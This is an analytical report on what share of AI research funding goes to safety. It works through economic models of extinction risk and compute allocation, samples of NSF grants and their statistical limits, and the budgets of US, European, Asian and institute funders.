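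Jones's full calculation also requires an assumption about how the risk falls as spending rises. In his baseline, the risk of extinction is 1% if nobody spends anything. Spending one year's GDP would reduce that risk by a quarter, and unlimited spending could reduce it by half. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. The table shows the spending he finds optimal in the baseline and when he changes one assumption at a time.

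| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

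Better safety research does not always justify more spending on it. In Jones's model, the best amount rises from 7.2% to 15.8% of GDP as spending becomes more effective, then falls to 12.5% as it becomes more effective still, because society can remove most of the removable risk for less. The best amount is zero if spending is ineffective enough, as it would be if only a tenth of the baseline risk were removable. It would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1%.

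Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The optimal spending on safety averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. When he allowed the initial risk to be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

These percentages look too high for the assumptions behind them, at least in the March 2025 working paper. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years would cost each person about $88,000, even if income is counted as only the $56,000 a year that an average American consumes. In return, the risk of death would fall by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the life that remains after ten years at $7.5 million, so this reduction is worth about $25,000. The discrepancy seems to arise because the benefit of spending builds up over ten years in the model, but its cost enters as if people gave up only one year of consumption.

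If the cost covers all ten years, the best spending in the baseline is zero, and spending 8.3% of GDP is optimal at an initial risk of 5% instead of 0.5%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The model can therefore still justify very large spending, but only for people who accept risks of roughly that size or give weight to future generations. The 1% risk that Jones presents as conservative is not enough by itself.

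Even 1% of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, more than 70 times what American universities spend on all computing research. Universities could absorb only a small fraction of it, but the curve includes no limit on how fast a field can grow. Jones's spending also covers anything that lowers the risk, which could include monitoring, regulation or better defences against engineered viruses. His results bear on whether society as a whole spends too little, but they do not give a safety share for an AI research budget because the model contains no such budget.

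### Whether the share should change over time

Two growth models suggest that the best share of research money to spend on safety may change from year to year. In Jones's 2016 model, society divides its research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. As people grow richer, they value extra purchases less and extra years of life more, so research should shift towards saving lives, even if consumption then grows more slowly.

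Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, extends this model to disasters that could end civilisation, with AI as one example among several. Scientists and workers produce either consumption or safety. The probability of catastrophe at each moment is proportional to

C^ε × H^(−β)

where C is now total consumption and H is total output of safety goods. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β how strongly safety lowers it.

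Aschenbrenner first considers a rule that keeps the share of scientists and workers in safety fixed. Consumption and safety then grow at the same rate in the long run. The risk falls towards zero if the exponent β is larger than ε, but if ε is larger, the risk grows without limit and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain, whatever the fixed share is. If ε is 0.5 and β is 0.3, for example, each doubling of consumption and safety raises the risk by about 15%.

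He then lets the share of scientists working on safety vary. When β is at least as large as ε and extra consumption quickly loses its value to people, the share should rise towards 100%. When β is larger and extra consumption loses its value more slowly, the share should fall towards zero, because growth makes the world safer without much further effort. A permanent share of one third is not the best policy in either case.

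These results concern an economy over many decades, and "consumption technology" covers much more than AI capabilities, but they are still a reason to set a review date for any fixed share. They also complicate the case for halting technological development as the safest policy. A later paper also called *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) finds that if a dangerous technology already exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is usually above zero, because growth can bring solutions sooner and makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety.

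### Gan's model of one AI laboratory

Gan's model is closest to the choice between safety and capabilities, but it divides computing power inside one company, between capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. Capabilities research starts with 50%, safety research with 5% and customers with 45%. Gan assumes these shares rather than estimating them for the industry, though they are roughly in line with some of Anthropic's figures.

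The model covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. More capable systems are more dangerous, since training each stronger system carries a risk and so does each month of using it. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later risk. A regulator chooses the shares to minimize the chance of losing control of AI, but customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no stage of development may be delayed by more than a year.

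If the starting shares of computing power never change, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Raising safety's share to a constant 14.8%, with all of the increase taken from customers, lowers the probability to 58%. The probability falls to 51% under a schedule that gives safety more than a third of computing power at first and returns it to 5% by halfway to the final level of capability. Doing more safety work early helps because early knowledge protects against more of the later danger, and because customers lose less when the laboratory has fewer computers and weaker models to offer them.

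All these probabilities are assumptions in a scenario or results of those assumptions, not estimates of the real risk. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for US regulation. He also takes from it the judgement that a stricter safety regime would reduce the probability to 40%. He treats this regime as a 12-month pause at the start and works backwards to find how productive safety research must be for the pause to have that effect. He writes that the resulting numbers "are not estimates". The best schedule lowers the probability to 14% if he starts from 25% instead of 75%, and to 2.6% if he starts from 5%.

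The fall from 75% to 51% also depends on assuming that half of the safety learning at the starting shares happens without dedicated computing power, for example from studying systems in use. The other half is assumed to have diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth. The model also assumes that safety knowledge remains fully useful for stronger systems, that the danger ends after 18 months, and that the regulator can tell safety research from capabilities research and enforce the shares.

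Gan varies some of these assumptions while holding the underlying dangers fixed. The table compares the starting shares with a rule that gives safety a constant 14.5%, again at customers' expense.

| Assumption | Catastrophe, safety at 5% | Catastrophe, safety at 14.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| Safety research 1.5 times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% |
| Safety research half as productive | 93.5% | 88.4% |
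| Safety research a quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Danger continues after the 18 months | 99.98% | 99.25% |

Nearly tripling safety's share lowers the probability by 17 percentage points in the baseline, but by only about one point if safety research is a quarter as productive. The benefit of spending more therefore depends mainly on how productive safety research is, which Gan infers from someone's judgement about a pause.

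Some versions of the model include spillover, meaning that each unit of computing power spent on safety also advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit spent on capabilities research. Under the 14.5% rule, this barely changes the danger, raising the probability from 58.1% to 58.7%. But safety research now speeds up progress, so customers lose less from it. A regulator who knew this could require more safety research and lower the probability by another 5.4 percentage points. In the versions without spillover, by contrast, a regulator who has to fix constant shares before knowing how well safety research works does at most 0.15 percentage points worse at this budget.

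The same logic applies to the logarithmic example. If each dollar of safety research also advances capabilities as much as 20 cents of capabilities research would, and b is 2a, the best safety share rises from 33% to 42%, because the university loses less capabilities progress when it moves money to safety. This holds only if capabilities research is beneficial on balance, since spillover makes safety research less attractive to a funder who wants to slow capabilities. Benchmark studies have tried to measure how much safety and capabilities research overlap.

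Much of Gan's paper is about who should give up computing power for extra safety research. If it comes from customers, capabilities arrive on the original dates. If it comes from capabilities research, progress slows, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but delays better services. In the baseline, taking it from customers is the better option if they could use more than 63.5% of the laboratory's computers once the 18 months are over. Cutting capabilities research becomes the better option when it starts with more than about 64% of computing power. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal work, so the true research share could be below 64%, but Gan concludes from those accounts that the computing power for extra safety research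 should come from capabilities research.

A university faces a similar choice between cutting capabilities and cutting applications, but Gan's reasoning does not apply there. It depends on one laboratory controlling when each new capability arrives, and no university has that control.

Gan also recommends spending on safety early, which is nearly the opposite of the pattern in growth models where safety's share rises with wealth. He assumes that the danger will be brief, whereas in the growth models it has no such end and richer societies care more about survival. A funder who expects a brief dangerous period soon has reason to spend heavily now and less later, while one who expects the danger to grow with the economy should plan for a rising share.

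### Applying the models to a university

Jones's model divides national income, Aschenbrenner's divides an economy's scientists and workers, and Gan's divides one company's computers. None includes a university budget, so using one to defend a safety share of, say, 20% at a particular university would mean replacing nearly every number in the model.

Even with better numbers, the model would leave out research that universities fund before the dangerous period begins. In Gan's scenario that period lasts 18 months, far less time than a doctorate takes. If he is roughly right about the speed of events, most of what universities contribute has to come from that earlier research.

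The largest gap in these models is the productivity of safety research. Jones lets the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate range from zero to 99%, which is close to admitting that nobody knows the value. He told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the estimate for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was. Gan says that testing his predictions would require measuring, among other things, the rate at which particular safety work reduces risk. Counts of papers or benchmark results would not provide that rate, because he measures knowledge by how much it reduces the danger.

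A funder can still use the equal-return rule without estimating the total risk, by comparing the proposals closest to the cut-off. It could ask a mixed panel whether the safety proposals that just missed funding would do more good than the capabilities proposals that just received it. The panel would have to judge expected benefits to society, including how likely companies are to do the work anyway, as well as scientific merit. If it consistently preferred the rejected safety proposals, the funder should move some money to safety and repeat the comparison in the next round. The panel's answers would be subjective, but actual projects are easier to judge than the survival of civilisation.

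## Samples of public research grants

None of these models shows how much public money goes to safety now. The most direct way to find out is to read grant descriptions and sort them by aim. The Federation of American Scientists did this in *Trust Issues* for NSF's computing directorate (CISE), the agency's main funder of AI research. The study covers fiscal years 2018 to 2022, ending two months before ChatGPT's release. Its results are dated, but nobody appears to have repeated the study for NSF's later grants.

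### How the Federation sorted 500 grants

The analysts searched NSF's public award database for CISE grants containing any of nine terms, including "machine learning", "computer vision" and "AI". They kept the search broad to avoid missing AI grants, and it returned about 1,000 awards for each year, many on other subjects. They drew 100 at random from each year's results, read the titles and abstracts, and recorded each project's main aim and, for some projects, a second or third. They then removed the grants that were not about AI and calculated how the rest of the money was divided.

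| Main aim of the grant | Share of CISE's AI money |
|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | About 6% |
| Interpretability | About 2% |
| Fairness | About 2% |
| Privacy | Under 1% in 2018, over 6% in 2022 |
| All four areas | Usually 10–15% a year, with no trend |
| All four, counting secondary aims too | About 18% over the five years |

The total includes applications, and also university computing clusters, which the analysts counted as capabilities. Leaving these out would raise the safety share.

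The 10–15% and 18% figures each include either all of a grant or none of it, even when the grant has more than one aim. Suppose a professor wins $600,000 for a method that scores better on a benchmark and is also easier to interpret. If the analysts judge the benchmark score to be the main aim, the 10–15% figure includes none of the $600,000 and the 18% figure includes all of it.

Including privacy makes a large difference by the end of the period. If the total for 2022 was 10–15%, excluding privacy, as ETO's definition does, would leave roughly 4–9%.

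### How far chance could move the results

Each year's estimate depends on a small number of grants. Suppose that 60 of the 100 grants drawn for one year concern AI and that 12% of those, about seven, are on safety. The standard error of a share p in a random sample of n grants is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

which here is 4.2 percentage points. The 95% range extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 4% to 20%. One safety grant more or fewer would move the estimate by 1.7 points. The figure of 60 is an assumption, but the range stays wide for other plausible numbers.

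| AI grants in the sample | Safety grants at 12% | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | About 5 | 2–22% |
| 60 | About 7 | 4–20% |
| 80 | About 10 | 5–19% |
| 300 (five years of 60) | 36 | 8–16% |

Changes between years are even harder to detect, because both years' estimates have sampling error. With 60 AI grants in each sample, chance alone could explain an apparent doubling from 10% to 20%. A standard test for a trend would miss a steady rise from 8% to 16%, at two percentage points a year, about two times in three.

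The Federation of American Scientists fairly concluded that the share had not shifted dramatically. It also noted that the government's AI research strategies of 2016 and 2019 both made trustworthiness a priority. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect of these strategies on spending.

The rise in privacy research is also uncertain because it may rest on very few grants. If the sample had 60 AI grants a year, the rise would be from about one privacy grant in 2018 to four in 2022. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time if nothing had changed. The study's summary gives the rise as 0.1% to about 5%. The 0.1% must come from one or more very small awards, because a single grant of average size would have been 1% of the money even if all 100 grants drawn for 2018 had concerned AI. The Federation dates the growth to around 2020 and could not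 explain it. If privacy's share stayed high in each year after that, the evidence for a real increase is stronger than a comparison of 2018 and 2022 alone.

Differences in grant size add more uncertainty, because the study reports shares of money and the formula above treats all grants as equal in size. For example, if there are 59 AI grants of $500,000 and one of $10 million, and seven of the 60 are on safety, then safety receives 33% of the money when the large grant is one of the seven and 9% when it isn't. A 10% sample would miss any particular large award nine times in ten, so it is a poor way to measure a field in which a few big centres get much of the funding.

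The study is much better evidence on whether CISE was close to the one third that Bengio and colleagues later proposed. Over all five years, the range in the example is 8–16%, or about 14–22% using the 18% figure that includes secondary aims. Unequal grant sizes would widen both ranges, but probably not enough to reach a third. CISE would have had to at least double the share of its AI money going to broad safety research in those years to meet the proposal.

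### What titles and abstracts leave out

NSF publishes the title and abstract of each award, but not the full application. An abstract may leave out a year of planned work on robustness, or mention trustworthy systems when the project is mainly about performance. The search terms could also have missed some safety research, since a grant on "algorithmic fairness" or "differential privacy" would appear only if its record also contained a general AI term.

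Ambiguous terms are a further problem. *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, from Georgetown's CSET, found that researchers split evenly between using "bias" to mean a technical component of an algorithm and using it to mean unfair discrimination. A plan to "reduce bias" in a grant abstract may therefore have nothing to do with fairness. Similarly, when abstracts described plans to recruit researchers from underrepresented groups, the Federation of American Scientists did not count those plans as fairness research, because they concern who does the work rather than how the model behaves.

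Sorting errors matter most for small categories. Suppose a reader correctly labels 80% of safety grants but also labels 5% of all other grants as safety. If the true share of safety grants is 12%, the reader will report about 14%, which is close enough for most purposes. If the true share is 1%, the reader will report nearly 6%, and most of the grants labelled as safety will not be safety grants.

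The Federation grouped narrow safety research with ordinary robustness research, so the 6% for robustness is a rough ceiling on narrow safety's share, although a few interpretability grants might also qualify. The true share was probably far lower. The Federation's example of a robustness grant is a project on training data that helps a computer vision model learn reliable patterns instead of coincidental ones.

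If one in ten robustness grants concerned alignment, human oversight or dangerous capabilities (a hypothetical fraction), narrow safety would have received 0.6% of CISE's AI money. A sample of 300 AI grants would then contain about two such projects, with none in most years. That is too few to measure narrow safety's share, even if every grant were classified correctly.

Counting only the grants that funders describe as AI safety produces the opposite error, an undercount. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sorts safety grants by research direction and finds only about $1 million for interpretability. The Federation estimates that interpretability received about 2% of CISE's AI money. Even if CISE accounted for only half of NSF's nearly $800 million a year for AI, that would be about $8 million a year. The counts probably differ so much because professors won most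 of the NSF money through general programmes and never called their work AI safety.

According to the same post, government funding for safety overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. That may be true of money that funders label as safety. But if safety is defined broadly, 10% of even half of NSF's AI budget is $40 million a year, so the government may have been ahead well before then.

The Federation suggests that NSF could require every AI proposal to explain how the project contributes to trustworthy AI, and tell reviewers to favour projects that do. This recommendation would make future samples harder to interpret. Some researchers would change their plans while others would change only the wording, and an analyst reading the abstracts could not easily tell which had happened.

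### Agencies outside the sample

CISE funds only part of the government's AI research. In *Spurring Science*, Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023) used a commercial grant database to identify 19,459 federal AI grants that started between January 2017 and May 2023. NSF as a whole made about 8,800 of them (45%), the Navy made 2,300, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, made 2,000.

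By these figures, if 12% of all NSF's AI grants were on safety, the missing agencies would have to devote about half of theirs to it for the federal total to reach one third. That seems very unlikely. But the federal share could easily be several percentage points above or below NSF's, and there is little evidence about which. Schoeberl and Dohmen did not sort the grants by topic within AI, and they say this work is still needed.

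The most important gap in these samples is military funding. The Department of Defense provides more money for university computing research than NSF does, and about a quarter of the grants made by the Army, Navy and Air Force were for AI. Some of that research may well concern reliability, since militaries need weapons and vehicles that work in unfamiliar conditions, but no sample like the Federation's shows how much.

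Companies received 23% of federal AI grants, compared with 6% of grants in other fields, and Schoeberl and Dohmen found that defence agencies were especially likely to fund them. Few of these companies resemble the laboratories that build the most advanced models. Of those that the analysts could match to a business database, 78% had 100 employees or fewer. A rule that reserved a third of federal AI grants for safety would therefore apply to many small companies as well as universities, unless it covered only academic research.

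The choice of agencies can change the number of AI grants in a sample even more than the number of safety grants. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) used a language model, with human guidance, to sort all 58,746 projects that NIH funded in fiscal year 2025. It identified 9,363 AI projects, or 15.9%. Schoeberl and Dohmen had estimated that only 2% of NIH grants were for AI, but they counted grants in the field of AI, whereas the newer study includes projects that use AI as a tool for medical research. The largest categories in the newer study are discovery research, prediction and risk assessment, and combining data from different sources.

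The average NIH AI project received $675,129, and together the projects received about $6.3 billion, roughly eight times NSF's spending on AI. If NSF gave 12% of its $800 million to safety and none of the NIH projects counted as safety, combining the two agencies would lower the safety share from 12% to a little over 1%. This calculation exaggerates the effect because only part of each NIH project's money pays for AI. The effect is still a reason to report each agency's safety share separately, or to exclude applications of AI.

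### Europe and China

European studies have mostly classified things other than grants, such as calls for proposals. The European AI & Society Fund's *How Public Money is Shaping the Future Direction of AI* presents an analysis of EU calls from 2007 to 2020 by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. Only 30.3% of the AI-related calls mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics. This figure isn't comparable with the NSF share, which is a half to a third as large, because a call can mention ethics in one line and then fund 20 projects on something else. If all calls were the same size, and safety projects won a fifth of the money in the calls that mentioned these subjects and none elsewhere, the safety share would be about 6%.

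*One Bad NOFO?* (2025) examines how US federal agencies govern AI through the objectives, judging criteria and restrictions they write into grant announcements, known as notices of funding opportunity (NOFOs). These conditions can make a project safer without making it safety research. For example, a city that wins a transport grant might have to test its software for discrimination.

The European Research Council (ERC) funds research that scientists propose themselves. Its project-by-project review, *Frontier research for Artificial Intelligence*, covers 1,048 projects from 2007 to 2022, worth about €2 billion. They include projects that develop AI, use it or study its effects, so the total is even broader than the Federation's. AI projects rose to nearly 15% of all ERC projects in 2021. The report also discusses ethical issues in these projects and possible safeguards, but this discussion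 is not a count of the projects that aim to make AI safer.

A later ERC report (2026) describes 238 projects that use AI in health, with a combined budget of €450 million, and explains how such research can help make medical AI safe and trustworthy. Many of these projects would be classed as applications under the Federation's rules, but a funder that wanted to report a high safety share could count the whole €450 million as safety research, because nearly any careful medical study might help somebody build a trustworthy product.

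The EU publishes enough data for a proper sample. Warso and Baumgartner (2025), in *Putting money where your mouth is?*, combined public records of projects funded by Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, with labels for each project's scientific field. They argue that the EU concentrates its funding on developing new technologies and gives too little attention to defined public needs. An analyst could use the field labels to find the AI projects, then read their descriptions to separate safety from capabilities, since a label like "machine learning" could describe either.

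Less information is available about China. *国家自然科学基金人工智能领域数据分析与研究热点变化*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, analyses AI grant applications and awards at the National Natural Science Foundation of China from 2018 to 2024 and traces changes in popular research topics. It describes the foundation as an important source of money for the field but does not count safety grants. In an older article, Sixth Tone, an English-language Chinese news outlet, reported that the consultancy Concordia AI believed China had not yet made a major state investment in safety research, through the foundation's grants or otherwise. This was an informed opinion from before the foundation's newer work on generative AI safety had shown results.

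A Chinese version of the Federation's study should be possible. *A Handful of Elite Universities Have Dominated China's Basic Science Funding*, from SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, describes a dataset of 746,732 of the foundation's grants across all fields. About 40 elite universities receive roughly half of the money in the foundation's prestigious "Key Programs", so a sample weighted by money would largely reflect what those universities do.

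### What a new sample would need

NSF's current share could be higher or lower than in 2022. The agency has since funded an institute devoted to trustworthy AI and opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but in fiscal year 2025 it made about 20% fewer new grants of all kinds. A new study could avoid sampling error by using a language model to sort every AI grant, as the NIH study did. People, preferably two working separately, would still have to check a random sample of the model's decisions to measure how often it put a grant in the wrong category.

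Newer abstracts may also need more caution, because a researcher can use a language model to quickly adapt an abstract to a funder's priorities. If the word "trustworthy" became more common after 2022, some of the increase might come from easier writing rather than different research. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) examines the use of language models in NSF and NIH proposals and award abstracts from 2021 to 2025.

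That study also had access to every proposal that two large universities submitted to the agencies, including those that failed. The Federation had no such access. Public award data cannot show whether safety's share is low because few professors apply or because reviewers reject their proposals. A funder might pay for more doctoral places or issue a dedicated call if few apply, or change its instructions to reviewers if good proposals keep failing. Any university could investigate the cause for its own staff, since it already holds their full applications and knows which ones won.

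## Published budgets of funders, universities and institutes

Unlike grant samples, which show what reviewers chose to fund, budgets show what funders planned to spend. They also cover years that no grant sample covers yet. Their main weakness is that they show safety spending only where it is labelled as safety, so they miss the safety research that professors propose to general programmes.

### NSF's safety programmes and its AI total

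According to the Federation of American Scientists, NSF spent about $20 million a year on dedicated trustworthy-AI programmes around 2023, or 2.5% of its AI spending. These included a fairness programme, the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, and an AI institute for trustworthy AI.

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, an NSF programme, comes closest to safety research in the narrow sense. NSF asked for better ways to monitor systems in unfamiliar conditions, and for methods of examining a model's internal logic to find behaviour that ordinary tests miss. According to McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of funders last updated in January 2025, NSF announced $10 million a year for 2023 and 2024. Of the $20 million total, $5 million came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. NSF's own contribution averaged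 $7.5 million a year, just under 1% of its AI spending.

NSF's AI total varies by source and year. Its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists $965 million for AI in fiscal year 2025 and $655 million in fiscal year 2027. Its web page *Super Intelligence* gives investments of "over $700 million each year". The table divides the same $20 million by each total.

| NSF's AI total | Amount | $20m as a share |
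|---|---|---|
| The Federation's figure, around 2023 | Nearly $800m | About 2.5% |
| NSF's web page, late 2026 | Over $700m | Under 2.9% |
| Spending plan, fiscal 2025 | $965m | 2.1% |
| Budget request, fiscal 2027 | $655m | 3.1% |

Only the first row is an estimate of a real share, because the $20 million dates from around 2023. The other rows show how much the result can change with the choice of total.

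The web page's title reflects a change in terminology. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to use the term "super intelligence", and NSF is replacing "AI" with it. Anyone who repeats the Federation's keyword search on newer grants may need to add the new term.

The AI chapter of NSF's budget request gives a single total for research, education, computing infrastructure and test facilities, with no separate line for safety. NSF lists "interpretability, control and robustness of AI-based decision-making" among about a dozen topics it will support, including computer vision, robotics and new hardware, but gives no amount for any of them. The safety share therefore can't be calculated from the request.

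The AI institutes are slightly more informative, since each has a theme. In July 2025 NSF announced $100 million for five institutes and a central hub. The themes were materials discovery, chemistry and drug development, education, the foundations of machine learning, and AI assistants for mental health. None of the five is primarily a safety institute. The mental health institute is the closest, because an assistant that talks to people in distress has to be reliable. NSF says new institute money for fiscal 2027 will go to AI for science and to the overlap of AI and quantum computing.

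### What the proposed cuts would do to the share

The administration asked Congress to cut NSF's total discretionary budget by 55% from its 2025 level, to $3.96 billion. AI funding would fall by only 32%, so its share of the budget would rise from about 11% to 17%. If NSF kept its dedicated safety programmes at $20 million, their share of AI funding would rise by nearly half with no increase in safety research.

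The amount required under a one-third rule would also fall, from $322 million based on the 2025 AI budget line to $218 million based on the 2027 request.

The cuts would probably harm unlabelled safety research more than the dedicated programmes, because unlabelled research depends on general calls. NSF estimates that under the request it would fund 8% of competitive proposals, down from 19% in 2025, and make 2,100 research grants instead of 5,800. It would support 13,000 graduate students, down from 40,200. These figures cover all fields, and AI would lose less than most. Even so, young researchers with unusual safety proposals would compete for far fewer grants, and many students who might have joined the field would not have places.

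The request is a poor forecast of what NSF will get. A year earlier the administration asked for $3.9 billion, and Congress appropriated $8.75 billion. The House bill for 2027 would give NSF $7 billion, 20% below the 2026 level but 77% above the request (COSSA, *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis*, 2026). The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28 (O'Toole, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*).

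Senate appropriators published their own figures only in November. McKenzie (2026) reports in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that they proposed a modest increase for NSF. The government is running on a temporary measure that expires on 11 December, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes both the amounts and the conditions attached to them as unsettled. If AI kept its 2025 share of NSF's budget, it would receive about $765 million under the House total, or about $957 million under a budget at the 2026 level. Both amounts are well above the $655 million in the request.

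### AI Forge

AI Forge, a military programme, may be the largest new source of safety money for US universities. NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, announced it in 2026. It will pay university teams to work on AI problems that matter for national security. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works with companies on testing AI, is a close partner.

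NSF describes three areas of research. Interpretability covers making a system's behaviour understandable to its operators. Control covers evidence that a system stays within set bounds, and groundwork for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". Adversarial robustness covers systems that keep working while an enemy attacks them. Control includes safety research in the narrow sense, and most of the rest fits the broad sense. The three areas contain 15 specific challenges, which the programme will revise every six months.

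DARPA and NSF describe the programme without giving a total budget, so it can't yet be included in a calculation of the safety share. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a LessWrong post, gives a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, for projects of up to a year. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, gives a cap of $1.5 million per project in the first round, including overheads but not cloud computing. New rounds should follow about every six months.

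If each of two rounds funded ten projects at the cap, they would cost $30 million a year, more than all of NSF's dedicated trustworthy-AI programmes around 2023. Ten is a made-up number, and the real one could be much lower. In late August 2026 the website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

DARPA posted a request for information on 1 June, with responses due three weeks later (DARPA, 2026). It received nearly 130, which DARPA's *AI Forge* presents as proof of urgent demand. The responses took little effort to write and were not binding, so they are better evidence that universities are short of funds than that they have 130 good projects.

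Each university may submit one proposal per round, so a university with several safety groups has to choose among them. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, and other foreign researchers need approval before the pitching stage. National laboratories may not take part.

AI Forge projects last 12 months. That suits a defined engineering problem, but a professor who hires a doctoral student with this money has to fund the other four years from elsewhere. If funding safety research at universities is partly meant to train researchers, one-year contracts are a weak way to do it.

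Eight frontier AI companies and more than 15 chief AI officers from the military and intelligence agencies helped define the programme's challenges. Companies, universities and government will all sit on the forum that funds and manages the projects. Company involvement gives researchers access to models and computing power they could never afford, and the results should come out under permissive open-source licences. But a company that helps choose the questions could steer research away from its own weak points, and independence from developers is one of the better reasons to pay universities to do safety research.

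Grants can also be hard to classify. Erwin Gianchandani, who heads NSF's technology directorate, said that AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities". The programme's working hypothesis is that research on interpretability, control and robustness will speed up the adoption of AI by industry and government. Someone sorting grants by main aim could put the same project under safety, because it makes a system more reliable, or under capabilities, because the sponsor wants to use the system sooner.

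### Britain, Canada and Singapore

The UK has published large figures for safety, but it is hard to work out safety's share of AI funding from them. In 2022 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, announced £117 million for doctoral training centres in AI, enough for at least 500 students. McAleese names seven priority areas, including health, defence, agriculture, the creative industries and "responsible and trustworthy AI". Trustworthy AI would get about £17 million, or 14%, if the money were divided evenly among the seven, but UKRI did not promise to divide it that way.

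In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became its AI Safety Institute and then its AI Security Institute. That is almost as much as the whole doctoral programme, and about six times NSF's yearly spending on dedicated trustworthy-AI programmes. But the money went to a government body whose remit includes regulation and international coordination, so it is weak evidence of how money is divided at universities. There is also no obvious total from which to calculate its share, because UKRI's £1.5 billion a year in research grants covers every field.

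Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$50 million over five years for a Canadian AI Safety Institute, or 2.1% of the total. C$2 billion of the total was for computing power. Excluding that, safety's share is 12.5%, but most of the remaining money was for helping businesses adopt AI and workers retrain, which is not research. Neither percentage is comparable with NSF's 2.5%.

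Singapore put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022. In 2024 it made the centre its AI safety institute and pledged more than S$1 billion for AI over five years. The first sum is about 5% of the second, but this is not a reliable measure of safety's share of AI research funding, because the centre began with general work on privacy and trust technologies and the larger sum pays for chips, training and industrial development.

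National AI budgets usually combine research with industrial policy. Ministers have an incentive to count computers as AI spending and regulators as safety spending, because this makes the announced totals larger. For the EU, Horizon Europe's project records are a better source than announced totals.

### What single institutes disclose

To calculate the share of a university's AI spending that goes to safety, we need both its safety spending and its total AI spending. Specialist safety institutes tend to disclose a figure close to their safety spending, and general AI institutes a figure close to their total AI spending, but hardly any institution discloses both.

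| Institute | Disclosed award | Average per year | Who pays | Part for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley | $11m over five years, from 2021 | $2.2m | Open Philanthropy | All, mainly narrow |
| TRAILS, led by the University of Maryland | $20m | $4m, if spread over five years | NSF and a federal standards agency | All, broad |
| Alan Turing Institute, London | £100m over five years, from 2024 | £20m | A UKRI research council | Not specified |
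| Kempner Institute, Harvard | $500m over 15 years, from 2021 | $33m | Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | Not specified |
| Mila (Montreal) and Vector (Toronto) | Up to C$20m each over five years, from 2021 | C$4m each | Canadian government | None; for moving research into business use |

These are single awards, not whole budgets. Mila and Vector also have provincial and corporate money, and Yoshua Bengio founded Mila, so the awards don't show that either institute does no safety research. The table mainly shows the difference in scale. Harvard's institute, which studies intelligence in brains and machines, receives about 15 times as much a year from one donor as CHAI received from its main disclosed grant. Some of Harvard's research may well qualify as interpretability, but the size of the gift doesn't show how much.

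The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), one of the Federation's examples, funds more than safety research. In August 2026 it awarded just over $515,000 to five new projects, in grants of $40,000 to $160,000, according to *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* (Ventsias, 2026). One project aims to make autonomous drones safer, which is safety research on any broad definition. Another develops a four-course certificate in responsible AI for public health, which is closer to teaching than to research. A third helps local governments with AI policy, and ETO's definition would exclude most of that work.

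TRAILS intends the grants to produce early results that the teams can use to apply for larger sums elsewhere. If that works, the later safety spending will appear in another funder's accounts. Adding up only the safety institutes' budgets would miss that spending, and including the other funders' budgets could count some projects twice.

### How safety institutes end

Many safety institutes are vulnerable because they depend on one donor, one host department, or both. The best-known case is the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and which did early work on the risks of advanced AI. By the institute's own account, the university's Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024.

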